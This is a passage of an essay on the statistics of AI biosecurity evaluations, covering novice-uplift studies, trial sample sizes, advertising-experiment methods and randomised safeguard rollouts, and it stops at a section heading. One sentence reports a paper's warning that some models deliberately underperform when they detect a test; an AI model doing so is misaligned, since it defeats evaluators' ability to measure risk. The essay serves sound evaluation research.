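Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, asked 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments to solve problems from eight sets of biology-related tasks, including the VCT. People had up to 13 hours for the longest problems. Everyone could search the internet. In the AI condition they could also use several leading models of 2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from about halfway through, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

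| Average score | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 |
| Test on handling human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 |
| One of three coding tasks | 16.7% | 77.8% | 4.7 |
| Long virology problem | 58.2% | 53.4% | 0.9 |

Across all tasks, AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe people with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but the interval is for an odds ratio. Odds are the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones. At 5% accuracy the odds are 5 to 95, and multiplying by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18%. People with AI therefore gave about 3.6 times as many right answers, which is still a large gain.

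The long virology problem was the exception. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the published paper describing the main method, and they suggest that this left AI with less to add. If so, much of AI's value on such problems may come from finding the right source. But the evidence comes from about 15 people, and the instructions left out a section needed for part of the marking.

Participants' access to AI was also assigned in different ways. Ten participants without a science background took the short-answer tests, with AI on alternate tasks. This compares each person with themselves, so differences in ability matter less. But the order was predictable rather than random, and someone who learned some biology from AI on one task could use it on the next task without AI, which would make AI look less helpful. The tests had about 200 questions together, enough to give a good picture of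 these ten people but not of novices in general. The other 47 participants had technical backgrounds and could program. Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned each of them to one condition, with about 15 people per task, so each comparison depends on perhaps seven or eight people per condition.

AI alone often did better than novices using AI. On a molecular biology test, AI alone scored 49%, while novices with AI scored 25%. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research, the scores were 61% and 42%. Presumably the novices sometimes rejected correct answers, or worded their questions in ways that produced worse answers. The AI's score would therefore have overestimated what a novice could do with its help.

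On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test covering many subjects, novices with AI scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. Zhang and colleagues think that working back and forth with a model helps most on open-ended questions like these. A few participants had found questions from this test online, which could also explain the result.

Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken. On the VCT, for example, they scored 28% to the experts' 22%. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and the novices had up to an hour and a half, so these results don't show that AI made the novices better virologists than the experts.

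### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The laboratory trial that Hong and colleagues ran in the summer of 2025 measured something much closer to the outcome people worry about. Most of its 153 participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. They worked in 39 four-hour sessions. Staff told them what to achieve but gave no guidance on how, and they had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

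Three of the participants' five tasks formed the core sequence: growing human cells, cloning DNA and producing a virus that doesn't cause disease. Together these three tasks model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Hong and colleagues kept the tasks separate and used harmless materials.

People in the AI group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The companies' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were off, so blocked requests are unlikely to explain a small effect. Firewalls were used to keep the control group from using AI, including AI summaries in search results, but four of its 76 members said in a survey at the end that they had occasionally used AI. Leaving them out didn't change the conclusions. The people who assessed the results didn't know which group had produced them.

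| Task | Internet only (76 people) | With AI (77 people) | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid | 59 (77.6%) | 63 (81.8%) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells | 42 (55.3%) | 53 (68.8%) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Cloning DNA | 14 (18.4%) | 12 (15.6%) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 9 (11.8%) | 14 (18.2%) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 5 (6.6%) | 8 (10.4%) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
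| Whole core sequence | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

Only nine people completed the core sequence, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but each lead could be due to chance. People had to grow cells successfully before they could try to produce the virus, so the AI group's lead in producing the virus may come partly from more of its members reaching that step.

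After seeing these results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They assumed that AI's effects on different tasks are related, so the results on each task influence the estimates for the others. They also allowed for some people being better at laboratory work in general. They estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a new task of the same kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the core sequence, the model's estimate is 1.32, although the raw ratio is 0.79. Because so few people completed the sequence, this estimate depends heavily on the other tasks. Whether it is better than the raw ratio depends on how similar AI's effect on growing cells is to its effect on cloning.

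Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into a total of 22 steps, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of them. The steps are far from independent. The same people appear at every step, and anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, so an early lead tends to carry forward. This makes the result more likely to arise by chance than 21 or more heads in 22 coin tosses, which happens about once in 180,000 tries. Using a second model that counted only how far each person got in each task, they estimated an 81% to 96% probability that AI helped people progress, depending on the task. That is decent evidence of some help, but much weaker than 21 out of 22 suggests.

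AI also seems to have saved time. Over the eight weeks, people in the AI group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average, and those who succeeded typically needed three attempts instead of four. A deadline can turn a difference in speed into a difference in success, because slower people run out of time. An attacker with no deadline might eventually succeed with or without AI, in which case the trial would overstate AI's effect on success. But someone who would give up after a month of failure might succeed only because AI made the work faster.

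The participants' own opinions were a poor measure of uplift. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to think it was helping them less, while people without it came to think it would have helped them more. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. In the computer-based study, people with AI scored much higher but expressed more frustration.

### Why the results differ

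To make the studies comparable, the table converts the odds ratio from Zhang and colleagues into a ratio of success rates. This conversion assumes that people without AI were right exactly 5% of the time.

| | Computer-based study | Laboratory trial |
|---|---|---|
| People | 57 across both conditions | 77 with AI, 76 without |
| How people got AI | Ten alternated, 47 had one condition each | Random assignment |
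| Time | Up to 13 hours per task | Eight weeks |
| Main outcome | Right answers | Completing three laboratory tasks |
| Success without AI | About 5% | 6.6% |
| Success with AI | Over 17% | 5.2% |
| Ratio of success rates | About 3.6 | 0.79 |
| 95% interval | About 2.4 to 5.3 | 0.24 to 2.62 |

Although the intervals overlap slightly, a gap this large would be unusual if the true ratios were the same. But the tasks were so different that there is little reason to expect the same ratio.

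Part of the difference comes from how researchers choose and mark test questions. Because of the VCT's web-search filter, people who have only the internet are bound to do badly on it, which leaves room for a large ratio between scores with and without AI. In the laboratory, 55% of people without AI grew cells, so even a perfect assistant could have multiplied that success rate by only about 1.8.

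Three of the eight task sets, including the VCT, also ask people to pick every true statement from a list, and the main score gives credit only if the whole selection is right. Suppose a list has five statements and someone judges each one correctly 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. They will get the whole list right 5% of the time (0.55⁵). If AI raises their accuracy on each statement to 71%, that rises to 18% (0.71⁵). A 1.3-fold increase in accuracy per statement therefore produces a 3.6-fold increase in the score. Zhang and colleagues also compared the groups with partial credit, and people with AI still did better, so the gain is real, though its size depends on how answers are marked.

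Success in the laboratory can compound in the same way. If AI multiplied the success rate by 1.42 on each of three unrelated tasks, it would multiply the chance of completing all three by about 2.9. So all-or-nothing marking alone can't explain why the effect in the laboratory was smaller.

Another possible explanation is that people in the laboratory used the models badly. They used anywhere from almost no tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) to 1.4 million, and 40% of them never uploaded an image, although a photo might help a model work out why an experiment had failed. But heavier users were not clearly better at growing cells, the only task for which Hong and colleagues tested this. The odds ratio was 1.39, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73, so heavy use might have helped a lot or not at all, even before allowing for selection bias. Novices in the computer-based study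 also used AI badly, since AI alone often did better than they did, but they still gained a great deal from it. Poor use probably reduced uplift in both studies, so it can't explain much of the difference between them unless it was worse in the laboratory.

Hong and colleagues also point to missing hands-on skill, which a video may teach better than text. The popularity of YouTube supports this explanation, but the pattern across tasks doesn't fit it well. Growing cells depends on careful technique and judgement by eye, so if hands-on skill were the main obstacle, novices should have struggled and AI should have helped little. Yet more than half of the control group succeeded, and the AI group did better still. On cloning, where a lot depends on decisions made at a computer, the AI group did slightly worse than the control group. These differences between tasks could be due to chance. Jia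 and colleagues warn biosecurity professionals more broadly not to rely on lack of laboratory experience as a defence.

Model errors are a better explanation for the cloning result, because Rodriguez and colleagues reread the transcripts and found frequent bad advice about cloning. But the two studies used many of the same models, so errors can explain the difference in results only if the models made more mistakes in the laboratory study. That seems likely, because in the computer-based study an expert had already written the question and included the details needed to answer it. In the laboratory, novices had to notice that something was wrong, work out which details mattered and describe them to the model. Hong and colleagues point out that novices may also fail to recognise a wrong answer or not know what to ask next.

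Mistakes also do more damage in the laboratory, where a wrong answer can waste days of work, than on a test, where it loses a mark. When people with AI in the computer-based study were completely confident in an answer, they were right only about 45% of the time.

The most plausible explanation combines several of these causes. The internet helps least with tests of this kind, and the novices taking them started with well-written questions, whereas in the laboratory they had to write their own questions, judge the answers and act on them. This is an inference from two studies that differ in many ways, and nobody has run an experiment to separate the causes.

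### Laboratory success is a proxy too

The 4.16 figure measures how much AI helped a small group of novices answer hard questions, and 0.79 measures how much it helped a larger group complete a particular sequence of laboratory work. Neither is a general measure of AI's uplift. Someone worried about a trained biologist who lacks one piece of specialist knowledge might find the test results more relevant, but Zhang and colleagues studied novices, so the gain for a trained biologist could be quite different.

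The laboratory trial also left out much of what an attacker would have to do. Participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, or combine the separate tasks into one project. AI might help more or less with this work than with the tasks in the trial.

Forecasters seem to expect the effect to shrink between the laboratory and the outside world. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and people with strong forecasting records about a future repeat of the trial. They would expect the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to double if the repeat found a fivefold uplift.

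A fivefold uplift could double the total risk if it applied to only some potential attackers. Suppose novices who need help in the laboratory account for a quarter of the risk. Multiplying their share by five and leaving the rest unchanged gives 0.75 + 0.25 × 5 = 2, or twice the original risk. The forecasters may have reasoned differently, and their answer is a judgement rather than a measurement. Even so, a risk ratio from a trial can't be applied directly to the number of attacks.

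Both studies also tested models from 2025. Rodriguez and colleagues found improvements in 2026 models, so the trial may well understate what a novice could do with AI now. No laboratory trial of similar size appears to have published results for 2026 models, although the MATS project listing refers to data from a 2026 study of novices. According to the METR piece, other developers may also build tools around a model in the months after its release. A trial of the model alone would miss the help these tools provide.

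The shortage of time and staff is a stronger reason than cost to use tests instead of laboratory trials. According to the METR piece, the trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, but four people had to work on it for more than a year. Like Ho and Berg, the piece suggests running perhaps two such trials a year, with benchmarks in between. That schedule works only if a company can act on a bad result after releasing a model. It can tighten the safeguards on a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall one that anybody can download.

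A trial could check a benchmark more directly by giving participants both test questions and laboratory work. Researchers could then see whether people with the same test score succeed equally often in the laboratory with and without AI, as they should if the test is a good proxy. If the success rates differed, the test would be a poor substitute for laboratory work. Equal rates would be encouraging but not conclusive, because someone who needs AI to reach a given score may be less able than someone who reaches it alone.

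## How large must a trial be, and what does a null result show?

Only nine people completed the core sequence in Active Site's laboratory trial, too few to show whether AI had helped. An advertising experiment can also be too small to show whether the ads worked, even with hundreds of thousands of participants.

### When 100,000 people per group are too few

Lewis and Rao (2013), in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, examined 25 online ad experiments by large US retailers and financial firms. Suppose N people see an ad and another N don't. The ad raises average spending by Δ, and individual spending has a standard deviation of σ, a measure of how widely people's spending varies around the average. Each group's average then has a random error of about σ/√N, and the difference between the two averages has a random error of σ√(2/N). Dividing the effect by this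 error gives the t-statistic:

t = √(N/2) × (Δ/σ).

Lewis and Rao count a result as statistically significant if t is above 1.65, because they test only for an increase. (A two-sided test, which looks for a change in either direction, requires 1.96.)

They then work through a typical campaign, using the median figures from the retailers' experiments. The ad costs 14 cents per person, and they assume the retailer makes 50 cents of profit on each dollar of sales. To earn a 25% return, the ad has to bring in 17.5 cents of profit, or 35 cents of extra sales, per person. People spend $7 on average during the campaign, but the standard deviation is $75, because most people buy nothing and a few buy a lot. With a million people in each group, t is 707 × (0.35/75), or 3.30, and the trial would detect the effect about 95% of the time. With 100,000 in each group, t falls to 1.04, and the trial would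 miss the effect nearly three quarters of the time.

Because the t-statistic grows with the square root of the sample size, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. Showing that an ad was worth the money is also harder than showing that it had an effect. Only three of the 25 experiments could reliably distinguish a 50% return from breaking even. The published version of *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015) reports that the median confidence interval for the return was over 100 percentage points wide. With an interval 100 points wide, a firm with an estimated return of 20% might have lost 30 cents on each dollar it spent or made 70 cents.

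Without random assignment, a larger sample reduces random error but not selection bias. Lewis and Rao give the example of an ad that costs half a cent to show and earns $30 of profit from each extra buyer. The ad breaks even if it persuades one person in 6,000. If the people who see it have "a 10% higher baseline purchase probability" than those who don't, selection bias will be 600 times the effect of the ad.

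A bias of 600 times the effect requires a gap of ten percentage points between the shares of targeted people and others who would have bought anyway, such as 15% against 5%, since 0.10 × 6,000 = 600. Lewis and Rao call this targeting "very modest", but that phrase would better describe a 10% relative difference. If the shares were 1.1% and 1%, the gap would be 0.1 points and the bias would be six times the effect. That would still ruin the estimate, but it's a hundred times smaller than the bias they describe.

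### How many people a misuse trial needs

Trials that score written plans can use the same formula as Lewis and Rao. In laboratory trials such as Active Site's, though, each person either succeeds or fails at a task, and the amount of random variation depends on the success rate. If a share p₁ succeed without AI and p₂ succeed with it, the number of people needed in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

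The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time when AI has no effect. The 0.84 comes from setting the trial's power at 80%.

In Active Site's control group, 6.6% of people completed the core sequence. To detect a doubling to 13.2%, a trial would need 7.85 × (0.062 + 0.115) / 0.066², or about 320 people per group, four times as many as Active Site had. If only 0.5% of people could do the task without AI, detecting a doubling to 1% would take about 4,700 per group. In both cases, a doubling would mean an expected 20 to 25 successes without AI and 40 to 50 with it. A trial's ability to detect a doubling depends mainly on the number of successes, so trials of rare outcomes need many more people.

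These numbers are small by advertising standards, because doubling a success rate is a far bigger effect than raising sales by 5%. But a laboratory participant costs much more than someone who sees an ad. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per person. At that rate, a trial with 320 people per group would cost about $8 million, and one with 4,700 per group would cost over $100 million.

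*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Gipiškis and colleagues) sets a significance threshold of 0.005 for novel causal claims, which would raise these numbers further. The threshold comes from *Redefine statistical significance* (Benjamin, Berger and colleagues, 2017), which proposed it for claims of new discoveries. It changes the 1.96 in the formula to 2.81, so the trial needs about 70% more people: 540 per group instead of 320, or 7,900 instead of 4,700. Without the extra people, the trial's chance of detecting a doubling would fall from 80% to 50%.

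Vaccaro and colleagues, by contrast, argue that overlooking a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm, so trials should keep the 5% significance threshold and have at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would matter for safety. Detecting the fivefold uplift they use as an example, from a base rate of 6.6%, requires only about 50 people per group, though the formula is rough when so few people succeed. By this standard, Active Site's trial was large enough.

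The two recommendations suit different purposes. A strict threshold makes sense for a paper reporting a new effect of AI, but in a decision about whether to release a model, it would make evidence of danger easier to dismiss.

### What Active Site expected

Hong and colleagues had planned for a much larger effect and a much easier task. They assumed that 18.8% of people would complete the core sequence without AI and 40.4% with it. To have a 90% chance of detecting that difference with a one-sided test, they needed about 75 people per group. Experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% without AI and 27% with it. If they had been right, the same test would have needed about 115 people per group.

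Both predictions were too high. The biggest surprise was cloning, where the planners expected 58.5% of the control group to succeed and only 18.4% did. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the observed base rate of 6.6%, the trial had only 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2, which would mean a rate of about 12.4% with AI. It had 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3, or a rate of about 17.5%.

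Five of the 76 people in the control group completed the sequence. For the difference to be significant on the test Hong and colleagues used, at least 13 of the 77 people with AI would have had to complete it. If AI had doubled the success rate, the most likely number was about ten, and that result would not have been significant.

A 2024 Anthropic laboratory pilot with eight people had the opposite problem. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports no evidence of uplift, but the people without AI also did surprisingly well, which left AI little room to help. Anthropic concluded that the pilot gave no strong evidence either way, which is sensible given so few participants. Hong and colleagues recommend larger pilots, so that researchers know the base rate before they set the size of a trial.

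### Ruling out a large effect

Other companies have drawn stronger conclusions from small trials. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, using either the company's Beam model or a rival, Kimi K3. The report acknowledges that the result was not statistically significant and that an outlier affected it, but still concludes that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors".

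Comparing Beam with Kimi K3 can't show how much either model helps people beyond what they could do with the internet alone. Low scores with both models would be some evidence that neither helps much, but that evidence is weak with only a handful of people. If none of ten people succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%.

A company arguing that its model is safe has to show that a dangerously large effect is unlikely, which is harder than failing to find an effect. For Active Site's core sequence, the 95% interval for the risk ratio ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial didn't rule out a doubling but provided evidence against a tripling.

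Whether this is reassuring depends on how much uplift the company will tolerate. The trial supports releasing the model if the company's limit is a ratio of 3, but is inconclusive if the limit is 2. The company should choose its limit before seeing the result, because after seeing 2.62 it could easily persuade itself that 3 was reasonable.

Anthropic did set thresholds for its 2025 trial of attack planning. A ratio of 2.8 was the limit for acceptable risk, and a model with a ratio of 5 or more would create significant additional risk. The ratio for Opus 4 was 2.53, but if the 13-point margins on the average scores are 95% margins, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.5 to 5. Anthropic said only that it couldn't rule out the higher level of risk, and it strengthened the model's safeguards.

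It takes more people to rule out a doubling than to detect one. Let M be the largest tolerable ratio and R the true ratio. For an 80% chance that the upper end of the 95% interval falls below M, each group needs about

n = 7.85 × [(1 − p₁)/p₁ + (1 − p₂)/p₂] / (ln M − ln R)².

The formula uses logarithms because they make the random error of a ratio easier to calculate. The table compares the numbers needed for several aims.

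| People needed in each group | 6.6% succeed without AI | 0.5% succeed without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a doubling | 320 | 4,700 |
| Rule out a fivefold increase, if AI has no effect | 90 | 1,200 |
| Rule out a doubling, if AI has no effect | 460 | 6,500 |
| Rule out a doubling, if AI multiplies success by 1.4 | 1,500 | 21,000 |

The last row is the most worrying for anyone hoping to show that a model is safe. If AI helps a little, as Hong and colleagues' combined estimate of 1.42 suggests, a trial needs well over a thousand people per group to show that it doesn't help a lot. Ruling out a fivefold increase is much more practical, but a company relying on that result would have to accept the possibility of, say, a fourfold increase.

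When a result isn't significant, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an equivalence test, which checks whether the effect lies within limits the researchers set in advance. The usual version has an upper and a lower limit, but a safety decision needs only the upper one, because nobody has to rule out that AI makes attackers less effective.

Even a very large test may be too small to rule out very rare harms. If n independent attempts produce no harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, so ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 attempts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) presents a theorem about tests in which evaluators try to get harmful output from a model. It shows that when the true rate is low enough, finding no harm is uninformative for any test the evaluator could feasibly run. The paper recommends looking for other kinds of evidence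 instead of building larger benchmarks. It also warns that some models can deliberately underperform when they detect a test, and more attempts wouldn't fix that.

A limit expressed in words is harder to test. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic once set its threshold for novel weapons at AI that could give attackers significant help. A model now reaches the threshold only if it can "functionally substitute" for experts who are in short supply. Anthropic reports that its models may give significant uplift but fall short of this threshold. A ratio between novices with AI and novices without it wouldn't settle whether the models can substitute for experts. That would require a different comparison, perhaps between novices with AI and experts without it.

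### Why small trials exaggerate the effects they find

Small trials can also mislead when their results are significant. In the retailer's campaign, the ad really adds 35 cents of sales per person. With 100,000 people in each group, the random error is about 34 cents, so an estimate has to reach 55 cents to be significant. Every significant estimate is therefore at least 1.6 times the true effect, and the average one is about 76 cents. A firm that got a significant estimate would conclude that its return was at least 97%, when it was really 25%. With a million people in each group, significant estimates would be only about 3% too high on average.

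A small trial isn't biased in itself. If the firm repeated it many times and averaged all the results, it would get 35 cents. The exaggeration comes from looking only at the significant results, and it can affect a whole literature if journals prefer to publish those.

Something like this may have happened with television ads. *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman, 2021) estimated the effect of advertising for 288 brands, using the same method for each and reporting every result. The average *elasticity*, the percentage change in sales when advertising rises by 1%, was 0.023 and the median was 0.014, whereas earlier reviews of published studies had found averages above 0.15. Two thirds of the estimates weren't significant, and only 26% were both positive and significant. Keeping only the positive, significant estimates would make the average about five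 times as large.

Low power doesn't seem to explain why so many estimates were close to zero, since the better-powered ones were even more tightly clustered there. But Shapiro and colleagues didn't randomise the ads. Stations often sell airtime in bulk and months ahead, so exactly when and where ads run is partly a matter of chance, and the study relied on that variation. The higher estimates published earlier don't seem to come from weaker adjustment for selection bias, because leaving out all adjustments for place and time raised the average in Shapiro and colleagues' data only to 0.042. Shapiro and colleagues name publication bias as another possible cause but don't measure it.

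Korkames, Stanley and Stremersch (2025), in *Meta-analysis of advertising effectiveness*, tried to correct for it using 538 published elasticities. If journals published everything, imprecise studies would find about the same average effect as precise ones. If journals favour significant results, imprecise studies will tend to report larger effects, because only large estimates from them are significant. Korkames and colleagues fit a line,

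estimate = b₀ + b₁ × standard error,

and treat b₀ as the effect that a perfectly precise study would find. After this and other corrections, the long-term elasticity was 0.03, less than a fifth of earlier averages and closer to the results of randomised trials. They argue that corrected averages of ordinary studies can be a practical alternative to expensive trials. That may work with 538 estimates, but misuse research has too few to fit such a line with any confidence.

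Misuse studies may also have a different kind of publication bias. Gupta and colleagues list several with null results, including a 2024 Anthropic trial that divided 30 experts among three groups. Researchers do publish null results on misuse, perhaps because companies have reasons to welcome them. A company could also hold back a trial with alarming results. Nobody knows how many trials have gone unpublished or what their results were.

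### Learning more from the same number of people

Recruiting thousands of novices isn't practical, so researchers have looked for ways to get more information from each participant. One way is to record intermediate steps, which more people complete. Detecting an odds ratio of 2 takes about 400 people per group when 6.6% of the control group succeed, but only about 130 when half of them do. Hong and colleagues chose one late milestone for each task in advance, but many participants failed before reaching it, so the researchers later divided the tasks into finer steps. An early step is only a proxy for completing the task, though, because a model that helps people order the right materials might not help them with the work that follows.

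Researchers can also adjust for *baseline covariates*, characteristics that they record before the trial and that help predict who will succeed. If these covariates explain a share R² of the variation in results, the trial needs 1 − R² times as many people. A test of ability that explained a quarter of the variation would reduce the number of participants needed by a quarter.

Lewis and Rao adjusted for past purchases where they could, and their intervals were still very wide. Adjusting for covariates would probably help little with the core sequence too, because even the most able novices usually failed. It could help more with growing cells, where people in the control group with higher nonverbal reasoning scores were more likely to succeed. Researchers have to record covariates before AI can affect them. Hong and colleagues collected their baseline surveys in the fifth session. By then,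 AI probably hadn't affected people's reasoning scores, but it may have affected their opinion of their own skill.

Testing each person both with and without AI, as Zhang and colleagues did with ten novices, can reduce the number of people needed by far more. If people's two results have a correlation of 0.5, this design needs a quarter as many people in total. People keep what they learn from AI when they are later tested without it, so the design works best for short, separate questions and badly for an eight-week course of laboratory work.

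Giving each person several tasks under one condition avoids that problem but adds less information. Suppose each person does five tasks, and results on any two tasks have a correlation of 0.4. Those five results give about as much information as single results from 1.9 people. An analyst who treated them as independent would report too narrow an interval.

Hong and colleagues pooled results across tasks, which narrowed their interval for the core sequence from 0.24–2.62 to 0.69–2.35 but required assuming that the tasks have something in common. Pooling across trials is harder because each has tested different models on different tasks with different control groups. If researchers ran the same harmless tasks every six months, they could combine the control groups, as long as the internet without AI stayed roughly as useful. Pooling only published trials would carry over any publication bias.

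### Preregistration and reporting standards

These methods offer little protection if researchers can try several and report the one they like best. *Preregistration*, which means recording the main outcome and the analysis in advance, adds no power but lets readers see what has changed. Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome before the trial began and a detailed analysis plan before they knew who had been in which group. After the trial, but still before they knew, they lowered the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original figure, because participants had received too little material to reach it. Because they didn't know which group the change would help, they couldn't have used it to produce a particular result.

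A plan for a misuse trial may contain dangerous information. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a secure register, hosted by a body such as the AI Security Institute, where independent reviewers could examine the method before the trial starts. A company could also record there the largest uplift it would tolerate.

Medicine has long had standards for reporting trials, and Hong and colleagues followed one of them. The nearest equivalent for dangerous AI capabilities is STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues, which covers benchmarks and offers only preliminary guidance on trials with people. Several of its requirements would suit trials with people well. Under STREAM, companies should report a measure of uncertainty, what evidence would overturn their conclusion, whether they registered this in advance, and how long they allowed for interpreting the results before release.

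McCaslin and colleagues mention Anthropic's trial of attack planning as valuable evidence, but say outsiders need to be able to scrutinise it. For example, the "± 13%" in its results could be a standard deviation, a standard error or a 95% margin, and each would imply a different range for the true uplift. Where details are too dangerous to publish, STREAM recommends that companies show them to an independent body and publish a statement from it. But companies could publish the size of each group, its results and the limit they set beforehand for every trial, because none of these reveals how to build a weapon.

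## Randomising regions or periods: could it work for AI misuse?

Trials with volunteers are usually small and measure proxies. Advertisers avoid both problems with geo experiments, which can change the ads for millions of people at once and count real sales. If an AI company could run similar experiments, researchers could count actual frauds or intrusions instead of grading written plans.

### How a geo experiment works

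*Measuring Ad Effectiveness Using Geo Experiments* (Vaver and Koehler, 2011) describes the method that Google used with its advertisers. Researchers divide a country into regions, such as the 210 US media markets. They must be able to change the ads in one region without changing them in its neighbours, and to count sales in each. Postal districts are usually too small, because people travel between them and ad systems misjudge where some people are.

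The researchers then rank the regions by past sales and split them into small groups with similar sales. To change the ads in half the regions, they would pair the regions and choose one from each pair at random. Vaver and Koehler found that grouping regions this way narrowed the confidence interval by about 10%.

Next comes a pretest period, when the ads are the same everywhere, and then a test period, when the advertiser changes its spending in the chosen regions only. The researchers keep counting for a while after spending returns to normal, because someone may see an ad and buy in a shop a week later. Finally they fit the equation

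sales during test = β₀ + β₁ × sales before test + β₂ × change in ad spending + error,

with one observation per region. The first two terms account for the season, and β₂ is the extra sales per extra dollar of ads.

One experiment used the same equation, with clicks in place of sales, and found that an advertiser paid $3 for each extra click. The advertiser's reports listed a price of $2.40 per click, so about a fifth of the clicks it paid for would have come through free links anyway. Blake and colleagues used a similar method at eBay.

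Advertisers have since refined the design. *Structural Estimation of Marketing Mix Model Parameters from Geo-Experiments* (2026) reports that they often run "go-dark" tests, which cut spending to zero in the chosen regions, followed by a cooldown period while the effects of past ads fade. Some analysts drop pairs of regions that behave very differently from the rest. *Optimized Supergeo Design* (2025) explains that this can bias the result if ads work better in some places than in others, so newer designs combine regions into larger, better-matched units. When a country has only a few regions, analysts can use the method in *Estimating Ad Effectiveness using Geo Experiments in a Time-Based Regression Framework* (2017), which relies more on changes over time.

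### Difference-in-differences

The simplest way to analyse such an experiment is *difference-in-differences*:

effect = (treated after − treated before) − (control after − control before).

Suppose a company introduces a stricter fraud filter in some regions and not in others.

| Invented example, frauds per week | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions with the stricter filter | 100 | 108 | +8 |
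| Other regions | 90 | 110 | +20 |

The filter prevented 12 frauds a week (8 − 20 = −12). Someone who looked only at the treated regions would think it had caused 8, and someone who compared only the two groups' later figures would think it had prevented 2.

The calculation assumes *parallel trends*, meaning that without the filter, frauds in the treated regions would also have risen by 20. Random assignment makes this true on average. If a government or company chose the regions instead, researchers can check whether fraud followed the same trend in both groups beforehand, but that doesn't prove it would have continued to do so.

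### Forty million people and 40 regions

People in the same region share a local economy, a police force and much else, so a million of them give less information than a million people drawn from across the country. Statisticians measure the loss with the *design effect*,

1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of people per region and ρ is the share of all the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between regions. Dividing the number of people by the design effect gives the number of independent people who would be equally informative.

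Suppose a trial covers 40 regions of a million people each, and one person in 1,000 reports a fraud during the test. If the underlying rate typically differs from region to region by about 20%, ρ is only 0.00004. But because each region is so large, the design effect is 1 + 999,999 × 0.00004, or about 41, so the 40,000 reports give only as much information as about 976 independent ones. With ten times as many people in each region, there would be 400,000 reports, equivalent to about 998 independent ones. To be much more precise, the trial would need more regions, or regions that differ less.

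With 20 regions in each group, this trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a change in fraud of about 18%. If past fraud rates explained 90% of the variation between regions, adjusting for them would cut the design effect to 5, and the trial could detect a change of about 6%. This is why advertisers put so much effort into adjusting for past sales. A company could estimate how small a change its own trial could detect before changing anything, using Vaver and Koehler's method. They take old data, assign the regions at random many times as if an experiment had taken place, and see how much the results vary.

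### What an AI company could randomise

AI companies often release features in stages, and a company could randomise the order in which countries or customers get them. It could also randomise how strict a safeguard is, or the order in which organisations on a waiting list get access. Chou and colleagues consider controlled rollouts useful for catching unexpected problems, but warn that live experiments are harder to design when outcomes are rare or users affect one another.

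A company must not give anyone more dangerous access in order to count the victims. Unlike volunteers in a laboratory, the people a fraudster might rob have not agreed to take part. The company could randomise the release of a new feature only if it had already decided, on other evidence, that the feature was safe enough for everyone.

Randomising an added protection is easier to defend, because everyone keeps the protection they already had. It is easiest to defend when the company can't introduce the protection everywhere at once, or doesn't know whether it will stop enough fraud to justify refusing some honest requests. If the company is confident that a filter works, holding it back from half the country is much harder to justify. The company should also decide in advance what result would lead it to end the trial and protect everyone.

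Such a trial would measure how much harm the extra protection prevents, which is less than the total harm that AI enables. Both groups would still get any help that both versions of the filter allow, as well as help from other companies' models.

Companies can also randomise periods, switching a stricter filter on in some weeks and off in others. Similarly, the advertising experiments in *Periodic Measurement of Advertising Effectiveness Using Multiple-Test-Period Geo Experiments* (Vaver and Koehler, 2012) rotate regions between test and control, so that each region serves in both groups. Switching back and forth works when effects fade quickly. It would work badly for malware, because someone who got help writing it in a week with the weaker filter could keep using it in a week with the stricter one.

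### Where regional experiments break down

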